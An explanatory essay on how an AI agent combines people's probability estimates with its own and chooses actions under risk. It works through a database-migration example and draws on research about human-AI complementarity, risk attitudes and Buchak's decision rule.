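The rule for combining two probabilities assumes that the engineer and the agent rely on separate evidence. Suppose instead that she knows only about the warning the agent has already seen, so she also says 3.9%. If the agent treats her answer as new evidence, it counts the warning twice and arrives at 13.9%. It then waits, although the risk is still 3.9% and it should run the migration.

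The agent can't tell from her number which case it is in, so it should ask what she based the number on. If the agent shows her its evidence before she answers, her probability already reflects that evidence, so the agent should treat her answer as an alternative to its own estimate and not multiply the two.

With enough recorded outcomes, the agent could fit a model that combines her answers with its own estimates, and so learn how much her answers add. Kerrigan and colleagues found that a model of this kind, which doesn't assume that the person and the AI err independently, was sometimes slightly more accurate than their method but needed many more examples.

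Falsely assuming independence can also inflate a risk model's estimate. In an example from Shaffer and Voicu, fifteen vulnerabilities in one piece of software each have a 2% chance of being exploited. Treating them as independent gives a 26% chance that attackers exploit at least one. If attackers would exploit either all of them or none, the chance is 2%.

People make this mistake when they combine an AI's estimate with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. It helped when the AI was confident and hurt when the AI was unsure. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their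 own readings, although both came from the same X-rays.

Radiologists did better when given the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, but they were poor at combining this information with the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to do this better, most cases are best left to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. An agent can avoid relying on a person for this step by collecting the person's independent answer and combining it with its own estimate.

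### Does the combination beat the better of the two?

On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between studies, and the tasks included writing and other creative work as well as judgments.

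Whether combining a person's judgment with an AI's helps seems to depend heavily on which is better. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team found that the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact condition for yes-or-no decisions. If the final decision follows the person and the AI whenever they agree, it beats the AI only if

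share of cases where the person rightly overrules the AI > share where she wrongly overrules it.

Whether a person corrects the AI or the AI corrects the person, the corrections must fix more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A person who corrects 20 of those errors but also overturns 30 right answers raises the total to 60 errors. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which people stop correcting an AI that is much more accurate than they are, so the combination can't improve on the AI alone.

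Combining is harder still for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when she can be sure that using its predictions will help. If she knows exactly how they relate to the truth and to her own, any new information in them is useful. If she knows only that they are somewhat informative, she can be sure of a benefit when the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, the condition is

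*γ* < *δ* × *v*,

where *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and *v* is the share of the variance in her own predictions that is error. An accurate person has a small *v*, so even slightly shared errors can remove the guarantee.

Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions with those of GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and combining the forecasts hardly improved on the people's recalibrated forecasts. Part of that correlation may be unavoidable, since two forecasters who both say 50% are wrong by the same amount whatever happens. On predictions of social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced the correlation on both sets, but it became negative only for the social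 science experiments, and the gain there was small.

Market prices pool many people's judgments, and blending them with AI forecasts has given mixed results. These are Brier scores, so lower is better:

| Questions | AI | Market | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AIA Forecaster*, heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, ForecastBench markets | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| *ForecastGym*, last forecast | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 |

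The last row comes from *ForecastGym* (2026), which blended the average of four models with the market price and gave the price 80% of the weight. The blend beat both sources only in the first row. In the other two rows it came close to the better source, so a blend may still be a useful safeguard for an agent that doesn't know which one that will be.

The engineer and the agent are better placed than most of these pairs if she knows something the agent can't look up. Dividing the work could help them use that knowledge. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the division may not have been the cause. For the migration, the engineer could report whether last night's backup finished and who will be editing records tonight, while the agent looks up the base rate and does the arithmetic.

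## How should a system turn a judged probability into an action?

Suppose the agent has corrected and combined everyone's answers and puts the risk of losing the records at 5%. That is below the 6% threshold, so it should run the migration. But that threshold comes from one company's costs. A company that would lose $300,000 if the records were lost has a threshold of 2% and should wait. A third might have the same costs as the first, agree that the risk is 5%, and still reasonably wait because it couldn't survive the loss.

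### Three ways to weigh the same gamble

Running the migration now carries a 5% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Waiting costs $6,000 for certain. Someone who cares only about expected value treats the 5% risk as equivalent to a certain loss of $5,000, so they run the migration now.

Economists usually represent caution with a concave utility function, on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A common choice is the logarithm of wealth. For a company with $150,000, running the migration has an expected utility of

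0.05 × ln(50,000) + 0.95 × ln(150,000),

which equals the utility of having about $142,000 for certain. The gamble is therefore as bad as a certain loss of about $8,000, and the company should wait. A company with $1 million and the same utility function would treat it as a certain loss of about $5,250 and run the migration.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule instead gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. With two possible outcomes, it is

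value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is just expected value. Buchak's usual example of a cautious person has *r*(*p*) = *p*². The migration is then worth −$100,000 + 0.95² × $100,000 = −$9,750, so she would wait.

| Rule | Certain loss that is as bad as running now | Decision at 5% | Action threshold |
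|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $5,000 | Run | 6% |
| Logarithmic utility, $150,000 in wealth | $8,000 | Wait | 3.7% |
| Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | $9,750 | Wait | 3.0% |

The two cautious rules differ when the stakes are small. If the loss were $100 and the delay cost $6, the company with logarithmic utility would run the migration, because $100 hardly affects its wealth. A company following Buchak's rule would still wait.

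Some common preferences fit only a rule like Buchak's. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) discusses a pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If *u* is utility, the first preference requires 0.11 × *u*($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million) + 0.01 × *u*($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can meet both conditions, but Buchak's rule allows both preferences, for example with *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million.

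### Whose attitude should the agent use?

In a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, written with a grant from OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast two kinds of agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits, though users may be able to choose from a menu, as they do with retirement portfolios. There are also compromises, such as an agent that copies its user's risk attitude except where that attitude is unreasonable.

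The choice depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if caution is only her strategy for getting money, but if she also objects to the gamble itself, he has harmed her even though she is richer. A proxy agent makes more sense in the second case.

One argument against copying the user is that caution in each decision can be expensive over many decisions. Postponing 100 migrations like this one costs the company $600,000, while running them all would cost $500,000 on average. Running all 100 would still cost more than postponing them about 23% of the time, so a company that couldn't bear several losses might prefer to wait.

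Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the tool because developers share responsibility for what their agents do and because users' attitudes are hard to measure. They want developers to publish how each option has performed. For an AI travel agent, that would include how many flights its users missed and how long they spent in airports. The developer of a database agent could report how often each setting postponed work and how often it lost data.

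### Measuring a person's risk attitude

According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, people's real behaviour and their general descriptions of themselves are better guides to their attitudes to risk than hypothetical choices between lotteries. In one experiment they cite, people became more cautious as the stakes rose only when the money was real. They suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then sorting the users into five classes. In their travel example, users in the most cautious class arrive six hours before an international flight, and those in the boldest class arrive one hour before.

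Later evidence supports part of this claim. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. Estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, averaged 0.61 for people's ratings of their willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reports of how often they did risky things, and only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

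But a reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. A common rule of thumb, which *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites, requires at least 0.5 for two measures of the same trait. Random error explained little of the disagreement. The two guides that Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer, an engineer's self-description and her actual behaviour, could therefore easily put her in different classes.

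A general question about willingness to take risks may also be too broad, so an agent that manages databases should probably ask about database risks specifically. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they took various everyday risks. General willingness to take risks predicted their answers on its own, but it no longer helped once the analysis included impulsivity, sensation seeking and attitudes to particular kinds of risk, whereas attitudes to health and social risks still did.

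In the most direct test with AI agents, the agents predicted people's choices better from their earlier choices than from their written instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 Americans made 13 choices between lotteries and wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One agent saw only the person's choices and another saw only the instructions. The agents then predicted 13 new choices.

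| What the agent saw | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Two well-chosen lottery choices were enough to match the written instructions. The written instructions fell short mostly because people described their preferences badly, since instructions that an AI wrote from the same choices did about as well as the choices themselves. People also couldn't reliably tell which agent would serve them better.

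This result suggests that an agent should learn a person's attitude to risk from decisions that resemble the ones it will make. The agent could ask the engineer, "What is the most you would pay to avoid a 5% chance of losing these records?" The question is hypothetical, but it concerns the right kind of loss, and the agent can use her answer directly. The result doesn't refute Clatterbuck and colleagues, because the lotteries paid real money and the agents only had to predict more lotteries.

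### Giving the attitude to the agent

Telling a language model to be "cautious" is an imprecise way to set its risk attitude. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), a study of AI agents that pick stocks, a "risk-seeking" instruction produced nearly the same output as a "risk-neutral" one. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes more concrete instructions, such as telling a model that it would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. These instructions changed the models' behaviour substantially but often made their decisions worse.

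Models also have their own attitudes to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a certain amount of money and a gamble with even odds. Newer models mostly maximized expected value, but several became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the gamble's expected value for certainty when that value was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. Five of nine models also chose differently depending on who would benefit, and were most cautious when choosing for a human.

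These gambles all had even odds, so they don't show how a model would treat a 5% chance of disaster. But they are a good reason to have ordinary software calculate the threshold from the company's costs and chosen attitude to risk, then compare the probability with it, instead of leaving that comparison to the model.

### A refusal can mean "likely" or "unacceptable"

Suppose the agent never asks for a probability and only watches what the engineer approves. She refuses the migration whenever waiting would cost less than $9,750, and approves it when waiting would cost more. Two different explanations fit her choices exactly:

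| | She believes the risk is 9.75% and cares only about average cost | She believes the risk is 5% and follows Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Most she would pay to avoid this risk | $9,750 | $9,750 |
| Decision if the company applies its 6% threshold to her belief | Wait | Run |
| Most she would pay to avoid a known 5% risk of the same loss | $5,000 | $9,750 |

Watching more choices of this kind wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations, even with different losses and delay costs, because under either one she would pay up to 9.75% of the loss to avoid the risk.

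When a person refuses to approve a migration that an agent gives a 5% risk, the agent has to interpret her refusal. If it assumes she cares only about average cost, it may mistake her caution for evidence of danger and postpone a migration that the company would want to run. If it assumes she shares its 5% estimate, it may attribute her refusal to caution and miss a warning, because she may have refused knowing that the backup is unreliable.

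The last row of the table suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. If the agent and the engineer both know the probability, her choice shows only her attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly propose that, after a bad outcome, the agent tell the user how likely that outcome had been and ask whether she still wants it to make such decisions. This works only if she believes the stated probability, which she may not if she has just lost data.

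The agent can ask the engineer for a probability before it asks for a decision, to learn what she believes. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) uses the same order with AI models, which have to assess each task's risk before choosing an action. If the engineer's caution might be slanting her number, the agent can have her choose between a bet on data loss and a bet on a wheel with a known chance of winning, as the Canadian analysts learned to do in their training. If both bets pay the same prize, her risk attitude shouldn't affect the choice, though her feelings about profiting from data loss still might.

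### When the answer straddles the threshold

The engineer might say that the risk is "somewhere between 2% and 15%". An agent that used the midpoint, 8.5%, would wait, but one that used the midpoint in log-odds, 5.7%, would run the migration. Neither midpoint reflects which values she finds more plausible.

If the company cares only about average cost, the agent needs the average of the possible risks, weighted by how plausible each one is. Suppose the risk is 15% if last night's backup failed and 2% if it worked. The average is above 6% if the chance that the backup failed is more than about 31%. Asking the engineer for that chance is more useful than taking the midpoint of 2% and 15%.

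The agent could also guard against the worst case by treating the risk as 15% and waiting. Waiting costs $4,000 more than running the migration if the risk is really 2%, but running it costs $9,000 more than waiting if the risk is 15%. This larger possible loss is a reason to consider the worst case, especially for a company that dislikes acting on unknown probabilities (ambiguity aversion). But if the agent always assumed the worst case, an engineer who wanted the migration done today would soon learn to say "2% to 5%", even if they thought the risk could be higher.

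A follow-up question about the cause of the uncertainty can help. If the backup is equally likely to have worked or failed, a correct answer about it is worth $2,000, because the agent could then run the migration when the backup worked, which is half the time, instead of always waiting. Repeating the original question would probably produce the same range.

The best option is often to make the action reversible. Suppose the delay from making and testing a fresh backup costs $500, but the backup reduces the cost of a failed migration to $5,000, the price of restoring the data.

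| Action | Expected cost if the risk is 2% | Expected cost if the risk is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Run now | $2,000 | $15,000 |
| Wait for the maintenance window | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Make a backup, then run | $600 | $1,250 |

The backup is the best choice at both ends of the range, so the agent doesn't need a more precise probability.

Migrating 1% of the customers first would also limit the damage, but a successful trial may be only weak evidence that the rest will go safely. Suppose risks of 2% and 15% are equally plausible. If batches fail independently with the same risk, one success lowers the average risk only from 8.5% to 8.0%. But one success would nearly rule out a bug that damages every batch.

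The range might instead come from two engineers, one who says 2% and one who says 15%. The agent should find out what each knows, since one may have checked the backup. But if both say 5% and only one wants to run the migration, they disagree about how much risk the company should take. The agent should refer that question to whoever is responsible for the loss rather than settle it by averaging.

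### Risks to other people

The customers would bear part of the harm if the company lost their records. They haven't agreed to that risk, and the engineer can't accept it for them, even if she is willing to risk the company's money. Suppose 10,000 customers would each suffer $30 worth of trouble, on top of the company's own $100,000 loss. The total is $400,000, so the action threshold falls from 6% to 1.5%, and the agent should wait at a 5% risk.

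An agent that copies its user's attitude to risk can easily choose the wrong action. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose owner hates being late. The car drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit to make sure she arrives on time, which she would consider cautious even though everyone else would consider it reckless.

The agent usually can't ask the other people affected what risks they would accept. Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, unless we know that a person's attitude is different. In her example, a driver whose back seat belts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them, but she doesn't need it to fix the belts first and arrive late.

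Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but not the harm of depriving them of a benefit. For example, if the migration also closes a security hole, waiting leaves the same customers exposed to hackers. The agent then has to compare two risks to the customers, and the more cautious choice may be to run the migration.

A sensible compromise is to use the engineer's attitude to risk only for losses that she or her company would bear, and to have the developer or the company set a fixed limit on risks to others. She could make that limit stricter for her own projects. If she asks the agent to loosen it, the agent should refuse, even if she has the authority to approve the migration.
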